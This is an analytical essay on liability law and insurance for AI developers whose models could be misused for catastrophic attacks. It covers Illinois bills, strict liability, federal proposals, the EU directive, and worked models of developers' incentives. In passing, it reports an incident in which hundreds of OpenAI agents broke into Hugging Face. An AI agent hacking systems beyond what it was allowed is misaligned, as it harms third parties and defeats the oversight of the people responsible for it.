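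OpenAI supported the bill, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, and said it wanted consistent safety rules across states until Congress acted. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) described this as a change of approach for a company that had mostly opposed restrictive bills. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstated the bill's protection, since developers could still have been sued for recklessness or for smaller harms, but it fairly described the protection a merely careless developer would have had after a pandemic.

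Anthropic testified for a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which contained no liability shield. It would have banned large developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and required yearly audits. Another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), would have let people sue developers over defective designs.

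The Senate extended SB 3444's committee deadline three times, then on May 22 sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). By then, Cunningham and fellow Democrats had announced a package of eight other AI bills (Schweikert, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*, 2026). SB 3261 had not passed the Senate by mid-May (FastDemocracy, *SB 3261*, 2026).

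The bill that became law was SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The act gives victims no new right to sue and leaves their existing rights unchanged.

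| Bill | Could victims sue a careless developer after a biological attack? | What developers must do | Largest fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | No, if it had published and followed its protocol | Publish a protocol and a risk report to earn the shield | None stated | Back in the Assignments Committee on May 22 |
| SB 3261 | Yes, under existing law | Not deploy models with unreasonable catastrophic risk; yearly audits | $1 million per violation | Not through the Senate by mid-May |
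| SB 315 | Yes, under existing law | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Law |

### Suing a developer for someone else's crime

In most cases, the existing law that applies is negligence. The victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the connection was close enough to justify making the developer pay, which is called proximate cause.

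People don't generally have a duty to stop strangers from committing crimes, but they can be liable for carelessly making a crime easier. If a landlord ignores a broken front-door lock and a burglar attacks a tenant, the landlord may have to compensate the tenant. The landlord's best defence is that the burglary was a superseding cause, an event so independent of the broken lock that only the burglar should be liable.

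Modern courts tend to accept this defence only if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). AI developers would find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen misuse, because they warn about it themselves, as Anthropic did in its share-sale filing. A developer that released a model with no serious safeguards could therefore lose a negligence case over what a user did with it.

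However, foreseeability is flexible, and judges sometimes use it to reach the result they think fair. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims about foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. States disagree about this and may disagree about AI too. Judges have also limited damages because the total would be "enormous" or "indeterminate". If they did so after an AI-enabled pandemic, a developer would be least likely to pay for the worst disasters.

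Even a sympathetic court would need proof that the model made a difference. Suppose that people trying to make a certain pathogen succeed 6% of the time with textbooks and a search engine, and 10% of the time with a model's help. Then 40% of the successful attempts made with the model would have failed without it. Because that is less than half, victims would lose every case under the "more likely than not" standard.

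The evidence might also be missing. An attacker could use several models, delete the conversations or run an open-weight model on a private computer that keeps no records. The developer also has mixed motives about keeping detailed records, which could help investigators trace a pathogen but could also help victims prove that the developer knew about a weakness. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence law may discourage companies from investigating their own risks for this reason.

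Few cases have tested whether a developer is liable for someone else's attack. In spring 2026, Florida prosecutors were investigating whether ChatGPT had helped a Florida State University student accused of killing two people on campus the year before. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the chatbot had answered questions about where to find the most students and what type of gun to use. A criminal investigation does not determine whether the victims' families can recover damages. In a civil case, OpenAI could argue that anyone can find out when a campus is busy.

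*St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings* is a closer test of third-party misuse. The plaintiff alleges that users prompted xAI's chatbot to turn photographs of her into sexual images. She sued the developer, not the users, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Causation is much easier to prove in her case than after a biological attack, because the chatbot itself produced the images. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and public nuisance. But none of the incidents leading developers had disclosed by early November 2026 involved widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

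### How doubt about liability multiplies the risk

The model from the first section can include this uncertainty. Let q be the probability that a court holds the developer liable after a catastrophe. A developer that cannot pay for all the harm then minimises

x + p(x)qy

The developer in the running example has $1 trillion to lose. If q is 25%, it acts as though it had only $250 billion, so it spends $1.6 billion on care and leaves a risk of 0.4%. That is forty times the optimum, because the developer can pay only a tenth of the harm and expects to lose only a quarter of the cases, and these two discounts multiply.

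| Chance of being liable (q) | Care the developer chooses | Risk that remains | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.0 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| 50% | $2.3 billion | 0.2% | $20 billion |
| 25% | $1.6 billion | 0.4% | $40 billion |
| 10% | $0.7 billion | 1% | $100 billion |
| 5% or less | nothing | 2% | $200 billion |

Nobody knows the real value of q, and it would differ between states and between kinds of attack. The 25% is only an illustration.

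A lower chance of liability weakens the incentive for large precautions more than for gradual spending. The delay in the previous section costs $20 billion and would save the developer $10 billion if it were certain to be liable. If the chance of liability, q, is 25%, the delay saves only $2.5 billion, and the company would have to be worth $8 trillion for the delay to pay for itself.

Negligence also loses its advantage over strict liability. If courts always caught a negligent developer, it would meet the efficient standard once its assets were worth at least 37% of the harm. Including q raises that cut-off to h/(eq), or $14.7 trillion when q is 25%. So even a developer that could pay for the entire $10 trillion harm would risk liability rather than spend $5.3 billion on care.

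A court can sometimes make up for a low q by multiplying the damages by 1/q. For the infrastructure attack in the previous section, at a q of 25%, the court would award four times the $125 billion of harm, or $500 billion, which a developer with $1 trillion could pay.

Multiplying the damages does nothing in the pandemic case, because an unmultiplied award would already take everything the developer has. Multiplying restores the full incentive only when the harm is no larger than qy, or $250 billion in this example. For harms between $250 billion and $1 trillion, it strengthens the incentive but doesn't fully restore it.

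A developer can also spend money to lower q rather than the risk. At a q of 25%, the developer expects to spend $2.6 billion on care and liability, all of which it would save under a law that made it completely immune. If it then had no other reason to be careful, the expected harm would rise from $40 billion to $200 billion. Lobbying for immunity could therefore be profitable even though the added harm to society would be about sixty times the developer's gain.

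### The case for strict liability

Strict liability would remove some of the uncertainty, because victims would not need to prove that the developer was careless. American courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. They rarely add to the list, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to add AI if they consider it socially useful. Supporters of strict liability therefore want legislatures to impose it.

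In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a bill that any state could adopt. The bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), would make developers strictly liable when their models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. It would also cover open-weight models for five years after release, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable.

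*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) argues that strict liability is the same rule that applies to other ultrahazardous activities. Care cannot make frontier models completely safe, a few companies profit from them, and the people who would die in a pandemic have no say in the release. Strict liability also suits a subject that courts understand poorly, because a judge would not have to rely on experts who may have ties to the industry to decide whether a particular filter was good enough. Since following common practice would be no defence, developers would have a reason to invent better safeguards and to cancel a release that was too dangerous even with them.

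If the ARCH Act raised q from 25% to 100%, the developer in the running example would spend another $1.4 billion on care, and the expected harm would fall by $30 billion. This gain assumes that victims win every case, though they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

The draft rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It has no similar provision for an attacker's deliberate crime, so a developer could still argue that the crime was a superseding cause. *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978) is a precedent against that argument. Thieves had blown up a store of explosives near Anchorage, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the companies responsible for storing the explosives were strictly liable. Explicit wording in the bill would be safer than relying on other courts to follow Alaska's.

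Strict liability also does little to ensure that developers can pay. The ARCH Act's findings describe harms too large for victims or the businesses that use a model to absorb or insure against. Those harms are too large for developers as well, but the draft does not require developers to hold assets or buy insurance, and passive investors would owe nothing. The draft helps more when a small company is involved. If a start-up worth $6 billion modified a larger developer's model, victims could collect the full amount from either company, provided both counted as frontier developers. A parent company that managed the development of a model could not avoid liability by putting the work in a subsidiary. But for a developer that already has $1 trillion to lose, the risk would remain ten times the efficient level.

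### The case for a shield

The usual argument for a liability shield is that AI developers receive only part of the value they create. Suppose a release earned the developer $5 billion, gave other people $20 billion in benefits and carried $10 billion in expected harm. Society would be better off with the release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would cancel it. Van der Merwe and colleagues recognise this danger, especially under strict liability.

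The argument is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary harm. If the $10 billion in expected harm came from a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion pandemic, the developer with $1 trillion would expect to pay at most $1 billion and would go ahead. Its inability to pay in full already cuts its expected liability by 90%. SB 3444 would have removed the rest of its liability for such disasters while leaving it fully liable for the smaller claims it could pay.

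Immunity is easier to defend if a developer has to meet a safety requirement to get it. The developer that faces a 25% chance of liability expects total costs of $2.6 billion, so it would accept any requirement that cost less than this in return for immunity. A requirement costing just under $2.6 billion would cut the risk from 0.4% to about 0.15%. As under the negligence rule, the developer's liability would disappear once it met the standard. But a legislature can announce the standard in advance, whereas a court decides on it after the disaster, too late for the developer to meet it. Victims would lose their claims, but a bankrupt developer would have paid them only a small part of their losses.

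The value of a shield therefore depends almost entirely on what a developer must do to qualify for it. SB 3444 required documents, but its only real requirement about care was that the developer not be reckless. If courts considered it reckless to spend less than $1 billion on care, the developer would spend $1 billion and leave a risk of 0.7%, nearly twice as high as without the shield. The bill would have been an improvement only if q was below about 14%, because a developer that unlikely to be liable would otherwise spend less than $1 billion.

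To write a better condition, legislators would need to know which safeguards are worth paying for and update the condition as that changes. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that even a conditional shield would discourage developers from going beyond the legal minimum, which could slow the development of safety practices that are still immature.

### Proposals in Congress and new rules in Europe

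Members of Congress put forward several liability proposals in autumn 2026, most of which would raise q. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The act was still a draft (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Most victims of a pandemic or a power cut would be third parties who had never used the model.

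Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill on hacking, the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley had argued at a hearing on September 30 that AI companies should pay for faulty products as other manufacturers do, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. The hearing followed the July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. Under the bill, a developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability, and the bill would not help the victims of a biological attack.

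The Hawley–Murphy bill includes criminal penalties, and Murphy said company heads could face prison. The threat of prison could deter executives even if damages would not, but only if they expected prosecutors to prove what they knew.

Earlier proposals were based more directly on product liability. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 included negligence and strict liability claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

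U.S. Senate leaders discussed a different approach in September. Their bill would have given developers a duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and might have let the government block a dangerous release, subject to challenge in federal court (Reuters, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). It would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks, possibly including biological weapons. The commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

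Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and began preparing bills on AI testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

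European law is changing sooner. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. People who suffer injury or property damage from a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence, and in technically complex cases a court may presume that a defect caused the harm. The manufacturer also remains fully liable when a defect and another person's act together cause the damage. This nearly settles the question that American courts have left open, although victims would still have to show that a model was defective because it helped an attacker. Like the American proposals, the directive can make developers more likely to owe compensation, but it does not increase the amount they are able to pay.

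### Regulating before the harm

Shavell considered both problems in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), two years before his paper on judgment-proof firms. A regulator tells a firm which precautions to take and checks on it before anyone is hurt, while liability lets the firm choose its precautions and makes it pay if someone is hurt. Shavell thought liability usually had the advantage in two respects, because firms tend to know more than regulators about their own risks and the cost of reducing them, and because courts act only after an accident, whereas regulators must supervise every firm.

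But liability works badly if a firm cannot pay for the harm or might never lose a lawsuit over it. A regulator avoids both problems. It can require $5.3 billion worth of precautions from any firm that can afford them, even if the firm does not have $10 trillion, and nobody has to prove afterwards what caused a pandemic. Shavell concluded that many dangerous activities call for both regulation and liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar view about AI, and would choose regulation if they could have only one.

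Shavell's case for regulation applies well to AI misuse in two respects: those responsible may be unable to pay for the harm, and they may escape a lawsuit. It is harder to apply on knowledge, because a developer understands its model better than a state agency does, although a national government may know more about pathogens and the people trying to make them.

SB 315 uses auditors to narrow this gap. From January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must follow a published framework for managing catastrophic risks, and each year an independent auditor must check whether they have complied. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

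The law does not set a level of care. A developer must describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, but it writes the framework itself. An auditor could find that a developer complied with its framework even if the framework let it spend $1.6 billion on care and leave a 0.4% risk. The developer can also change the framework, even for its own convenience, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

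The fines are also tiny compared with the cost of the safety measures. If a developer's framework required the $20 billion delay, breaking that promise would cost the developer at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The delay would reduce its expected liability by only $2.5 billion at a q of 25%, so a fine would have to exceed $17.5 billion to change its decision, even if the state was sure to impose it. That is almost 6,000 times the largest fine in SB 315, but it is less than 0.2% of the harm from the pandemic, and Anthropic could pay it from its cash. Insolvency doesn't prevent such fines from working, because a fine imposed before a catastrophe needs to match only what the developer saves by being careless.

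SB 315 could have more effect through lawsuits than through its fines. Developers must keep the full audit report while a model is in use and for five years afterwards. The law exempts the state's copies from public-records requests, but it does not stop victims from demanding the report in a lawsuit. A report that described a weakness the developer had ignored would be strong evidence of negligence. If audits raised q from 25% to 50%, the risk in the running example would halve, to 0.2%. A favourable report would help the developer, though courts normally treat compliance with regulations as evidence of care, not as a complete defence. SB 3261 would have given victims a stronger argument because it would have banned unreasonable risk, and courts often treat breaking a safety law as powerful evidence of negligence.

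The power to stop a release would be closer to what Shavell had in mind. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which it shared with members of Congress in autumn 2026, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts. Such an order would bind a start-up and a trillion-dollar company equally. But a judge might not issue one over a 2% risk of a pandemic, the kind of risk that makes the $20 billion delay worthwhile. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, possibly including Illinois's new audit requirement.

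## Mandatory liability insurance and the AI insurance market of 2026

Officials could require an AI developer to find an insurer willing to cover its model, just as most American states require drivers to have insurance. Officials would then not have to judge the model themselves. The insurer would have a reason to find out how dangerous the model was before agreeing on a price, because it would lose its own money after a catastrophe.

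### How compulsory cover could restore the incentive

Under the assumptions of the running example, a developer with $60 billion to lose spends about $180 million on care and leaves a 1.67% risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Another $288 million of care would lower the risk to 1.25% and reduce expected harm by about $42 billion. But the developer's own expected loss would fall by only $250 million, so it does not spend the money.

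Suppose the law now makes this developer buy $20 billion of liability cover. After a catastrophe, the insurer would pay victims $20 billion on top of everything the developer owned. To break even, the insurer must charge $20 billion times the probability of a catastrophe, or $333 million at a risk of 1.67% and $250 million at a risk of 1.25%. If the insurer can see how careful the developer is and sets the premium accordingly, extra care saves the developer $83 million in premiums as well as $250 million in expected losses of its own. Together, these savings exceed the $288 million cost of the extra care, so the developer takes it.

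With premiums that track care, a developer that cannot pay for all the harm minimises

x + p(x)(y + c)

where c is the amount of cover. (Paying the premium also leaves the developer with slightly less to lose, which these figures ignore.) If c equalled the whole shortfall, h − y, the developer would face the same sum as society and choose the efficient level of care. For the developer with $1 trillion, that would take $9 trillion of cover.

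In his 2005 paper, Shavell analysed a law requiring a firm's assets and insurance to total at least a set amount. He found that it makes firms more careful if insurers can observe care. It also makes firms think harder about whether to engage in a risky activity. In his example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Their expected liability without insurance is $1,000, so they would engage in an activity worth $3,000 to them, but not if they had to buy $500,000 of cover for $5,000. The law can also shut out people whose activity is worth the risk but who cannot afford the premium. Shavell thinks this matters less for firms, which may be able to borrow against future profits. He therefore favours full compulsory cover for firms that endanger strangers, provided insurers can observe care.

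A judgment-proof firm has no financial reason to buy such cover voluntarily, because the premium pays for losses that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell imagines someone with $10,000 and a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Uninsured, they expect to lose $1,000. If they pay $100 for $1,000 of cover, they still have a 10% chance of losing their remaining $9,900, so their expected costs rise to $1,090. Similarly, if the developer that has $60 billion bought $20 billion of cover, its expected costs would rise by about $288 million, even at a fair price.

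### When the insurer cannot observe care

Insurance creates moral hazard if the premium is the same however careful the developer is, because the developer has less incentive to take care when the insurer bears part of the loss. For the infrastructure attack that would cause $125 billion of harm, a developer with $1 trillion and no insurance would leave a risk of 0.8%. With $20 billion of cover at a flat premium, an attack would cost the developer only $105 billion, and it would let the risk rise to 0.95%.

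This ordinary moral hazard disappears when a disaster would bankrupt the firm with or without insurance. But Shavell points out that a firm cannot lose money it has already spent on premiums. In one of his examples, an accident would cause harm of 100, and care costing 2.49 cuts its probability from 15% to 10%. A firm with assets of 50 takes care, because doing so reduces its expected losses by 2.50. If the law makes it buy insurance at a premium of about 4, it has only 46 left to lose. Care would then reduce its expected losses by only 2.30, which is less than care costs, so the firm stops taking it.

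For a rare catastrophe, this effect is tiny. A flat premium for $20 billion of cover would raise the risk left by the developer with $60 billion from 1.67% to 1.68%.

Shavell finds that a minimum asset requirement may work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how much care firms take. The asset requirement keeps out the firms with the fewest assets without weakening the others' incentives to take care. If insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement, because it also makes the firms that stay in business more careful.

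Even a flat premium can stop a release that should not go ahead. Without insurance, a developer worth $6 billion would take no care and expect to lose $120 million to a judgment. Buying $20 billion of cover would raise its expected costs to more than $500 million, so a release worth $300 million would no longer be profitable.

### What insurers sell in 2026

AI companies have ordinary business policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance. According to Trout, brokers in 2025 generally expected these policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as copyright claims and chatbots' false answers. But Hindustan Times reports an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is "silent", meaning that the policy neither expressly includes nor excludes it. American courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, which gives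 insurers a reason to add exclusions.

Verisk, whose standard policy forms are common in the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others for AI agents. AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that can now use the generative AI exclusions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal" and worries that businesses will avoid AI if they cannot insure it.

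When an insurance policy excludes a harm, a developer that can afford to pay for that harm has more reason to prevent it, because no insurer shares the cost. Shavell notes that even a ban on liability insurance might increase care, because people who dislike risk would otherwise insure against part of what they could lose.

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI, but only in small amounts. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, which is one 200,000th of the harm in the running example. That cover might not apply to misuse, since a model that gives an attacker accurate instructions has not made an error in the usual sense. An employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), writing for the Institute for Law & AI, lists his own firm alongside Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch as start-ups competing to help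 insurers price AI risk and provide dedicated cover.

George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told reporters that the largest developers want to buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that cover on this scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Rune Kvist, who worked at Anthropic before co-founding AIUC, also sees gaps in the available insurance. Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage Marsh Risk, said there was too little capacity to cover every risk created by the AI boom. In October he urged insurers not to exclude AI, and his firm said it would advise clients to avoid insurers that did.

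These speakers all have a financial interest in AI insurance. Testudo and AIUC sell it, and Trout works for AIUC. Marsh is a broker, so it represents the companies that buy insurance but earns money by arranging cover. Their claims about scarcity are still credible, because Anthropic, which doesn't sell insurance, warned its investors that it might not find enough cover.

Developers want billions of dollars of cover partly because they face many claims they could pay themselves, and insurance spreads the cost of those claims. Corporate customers also often insist that suppliers have insurance, and a policy may reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk. None of this gives a developer a reason to insure against claims for which it is judgment-proof, such as those from a pandemic that would bankrupt it anyway.

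### What $20 billion of cover would change

Trout estimates that one company could buy at most $20 billion of commercial cover. He based this on the largest policies he found, which were held by airlines and nuclear operators. Those policies were in the low billions, and some companies hold several. The estimate is generous for AI misuse, because nobody has sold close to $20 billion of cover for it.

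The table shows what this cover would do if premiums tracked care perfectly. It also shows the effect of $2 billion in cover, the minimum Trout suggests a law might require.

| Developer's ability to pay | Risk without insurance | Risk with $2 billion of cover | Risk with $20 billion of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.100% | 0.0998% | 0.098% |
| $200 billion | 0.50% | 0.495% | 0.45% |
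| $60 billion | 1.67% | 1.61% | 1.25% |
| $6 billion | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For the developer with $1 trillion, this cover would reduce risk no more than an extra $20 billion from investors would. The developer with $60 billion would cut its risk by a quarter. The smallest developer would still take no care, because it and its insurer would have only $26 billion at stake between them, and even the first dollar of care is not worth spending until that total exceeds $50 billion. Compulsory insurance therefore reduces risk most at medium-sized companies, and the leading developers are now larger than that.

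Trout puts the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, roughly their assets minus what they expect to owe, at $1.1 trillion. If they pledged all of it to the developer with $1 trillion, the risk would fall to about 0.05%, still almost five times the efficient level. The insurers would also have no surplus left to cover other disasters, such as hurricanes.

These figures assume that the developer would certainly be liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that compulsory insurance does little by itself, because a liability insurer pays only if the developer owes damages. If the chance of being held liable were 25%, the developer with $60 billion and $20 billion of cover would act as though only $20 billion was at stake and take no care, just as it would without insurance. Under the liability shield in Illinois's SB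 3444, an insurer would have owed nothing for a pandemic if the developer met the bill's conditions.

### Cover for someone else's crime

The insurance discussed here would cover the developer against claims that its carelessness made someone else's attack possible. It would not cover the attacker, because insurers do not cover people for the consequences of their own attacks. Similarly, insurance for the landlord with the broken lock would pay the injured tenant, not the burglar.

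A policy that covers a developer's carelessness may still exclude the kind of disaster that results. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. He expects insurers to exclude biological and chemical harm too, unless the law forbids such exclusions.

Disputes over who was behind an attack can delay payment for years. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which the American government blamed on Russia's military. Merck's insurers argued that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the last insurers settled in January 2024. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its insurers to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies.

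Terrorism insurance is the nearest existing model for cover against deliberate mass harm. Before September 11, 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks, affordable cover became scarce, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, who may decline it. After a large attack, the Treasury pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. The scheme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year, which is 1% of the harm in the running example. Congress last extended it in 2019, to the end of 2027.

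The act might not apply to an AI-enabled attack. The Treasury secretary must first certify the attack as terrorism, which means the attacker must have wanted to coerce civilians or influence the government. An attack by someone who released a pathogen because of a private grudge might not qualify. Insurers also don't have to make terrorism cover broader than the rest of a policy, so a policy that excludes all biological harm can exclude biological terrorism too. The Treasury charges insurers no premium in advance for its support, so it has no premium to lower for those who are careful.

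A pandemic would also produce many claims at once. Insurers normally rely on only a few customers having large losses in the same year, but in a pandemic the developer's insurer might also face claims from closed businesses and the families of people with life insurance. Property insurers took heavy losses on closed businesses during the coronavirus pandemic, partly because courts found that policies covered pandemics when the insurers thought they had excluded them. Cyber insurers also suffered, as criminals exploited the move to working from home.

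Insurers are companies with limited liability, so they can be judgment-proof too. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence, which Trout takes as evidence that regulators force them to plan for disasters. But a catastrophe with an annual probability of 0.1% is rarer than the one-in-200 event these rules are designed for. An insurer could collect premiums for such a risk for decades and go bankrupt when it had to pay. The risk of bankruptcy also weakens its incentive to check on the developer. Trout would reduce the danger by letting only insurers with high financial-strength ratings provide compulsory cover.

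Pricing the risk is difficult because there is no record of losses from AI-enabled pandemics. In a new market, insurers often sell small policies and use the resulting claims to set prices. That doesn't work for a disaster that may happen only once. Insurers would have to work out how attacks could succeed and how well each safeguard would stop them. To reward extra care by the developer that has $60 billion, its insurer would need to distinguish a 1.67% risk from a 1.25% risk by this analysis alone.

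Insurers have sometimes managed with little data. Trout cites a 1981 study of nuclear insurance premiums, which implied one serious accident every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The American government estimated one every 20,000 years, and later accident data showed that the insurers were closer. Life insurers coped fairly well with the coronavirus because they had planned for pandemics. Trout concludes that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they have thought about and badly with ones they haven't, such as terrorism before 2001. They have at least thought about AI-enabled biological attacks. But AI models change faster than the reactors that nuclear engineers could study, and a developer may replace its model several times a year.

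Attackers also adapt, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. A safeguard that stopped every attempt last year may fail once someone finds a way around it. If one developer improves its safeguards, an attacker may move to another developer's model, which would save the first developer's insurer money without making the public safer. An insurer that covered all the developers would save nothing from such a move, but it could do little about uninsured open-weight models.

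Insurance can attract criminals. Kidnappers may demand more if they know a victim has ransom insurance, and Trout mentions the same problem with ransomware. This is a smaller worry for mass-casualty attacks, since someone who wants to kill a million people does not profit from the developer's policy.

High uncertainty makes cover expensive. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10% of the amount insured for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover. At 6%, $20 billion of cover would cost $1.2 billion, about 60 times the expected payout by the developer with $1 trillion. Such a premium would make releasing a model less attractive, but it would increase care only if the insurer lowered it for safer developers. That is unlikely if the insurer charges 6% because it can't tell which developers are safer.

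### Insurers as private regulators

The calculations so far treat insurance only as money added to what the developer could lose. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can also prevent losses by collecting information about accidents, inspecting their customers and refusing to cover those who ignore safety rules. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money on every loss it prevents. American car insurers tested how well cars protected people in crashes long before the federal regulator did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30% safer. Those drivers had volunteered and were safer to begin with, so a reluctant AI developer might respond less.

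Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have little reason to make the world safer. If one insurer pays for research that makes its customers less risky, competitors that paid nothing for it can offer those customers lower premiums. A customer who has become much safer may also buy less insurance, though compulsory cover would prevent that.

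Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) apply this scepticism to AI in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* by looking at cyber insurance. As Trout describes their work, cyber insurers set prices mainly by a company's size and industry because they struggle to judge its security. Some also hire lawyers who keep damaging information from coming out after an attack, which reduces the customer's liability without reducing the harm.

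Like a developer, an insurer can save money by lowering q, the chance of liability, instead of the risk of harm. Halving either one halves its expected payout. If advising a developer not to keep records costs less than building a better safeguard, the insurer has a reason to give that advice. Clear strict liability would leave less room for these tactics, though they could still make causation harder to prove.

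Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives cyber insurers more credit, arguing that their caution in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, standard across industry. An insurer can insist on such a measure without knowing exactly how much it lowers the risk. Trout suggests that AI insurers could likewise require particular protections before covering a developer. He also points out that cyber insurance has stayed profitable, with insurers paying out only 32% of premiums in 2017 despite two major attacks that year. This is evidence that insurers charged enough, but it doesn't show that they made anyone safer.

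Trout thinks which side is right depends on how the law is designed. He opposes a broad requirement for small amounts of cover, such as $100 million for every AI business, because insurers would compete on price and exclude catastrophes. The largest companies would use captives, which are insurance companies they own. A captive doesn't increase what a developer could lose, because the developer already owns the money it pays out.

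Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to hold at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including biological attacks and infrastructure failures. The law would ban captive insurers that cover only their parent company. Trout expects that few insurers, if any, would sell much more than $500 million of such cover, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If the developers refused, the government would force existing insurers to provide the cover jointly, through a pool like the one for American nuclear plants. Trout prefers a mutual because its members would share the savings from fewer losses and could lend it engineers who understand the models.

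Covering $2 billion in losses would give this insurer little financial reason to be strict with a large company. At a risk of 0.1%, it would expect to pay out only $2 million, which would not buy much expert testing. If it required a safeguard that cost the developer $700 million and halved the risk, expected harm would fall by $5 billion, but the insurer would save only $1 million.

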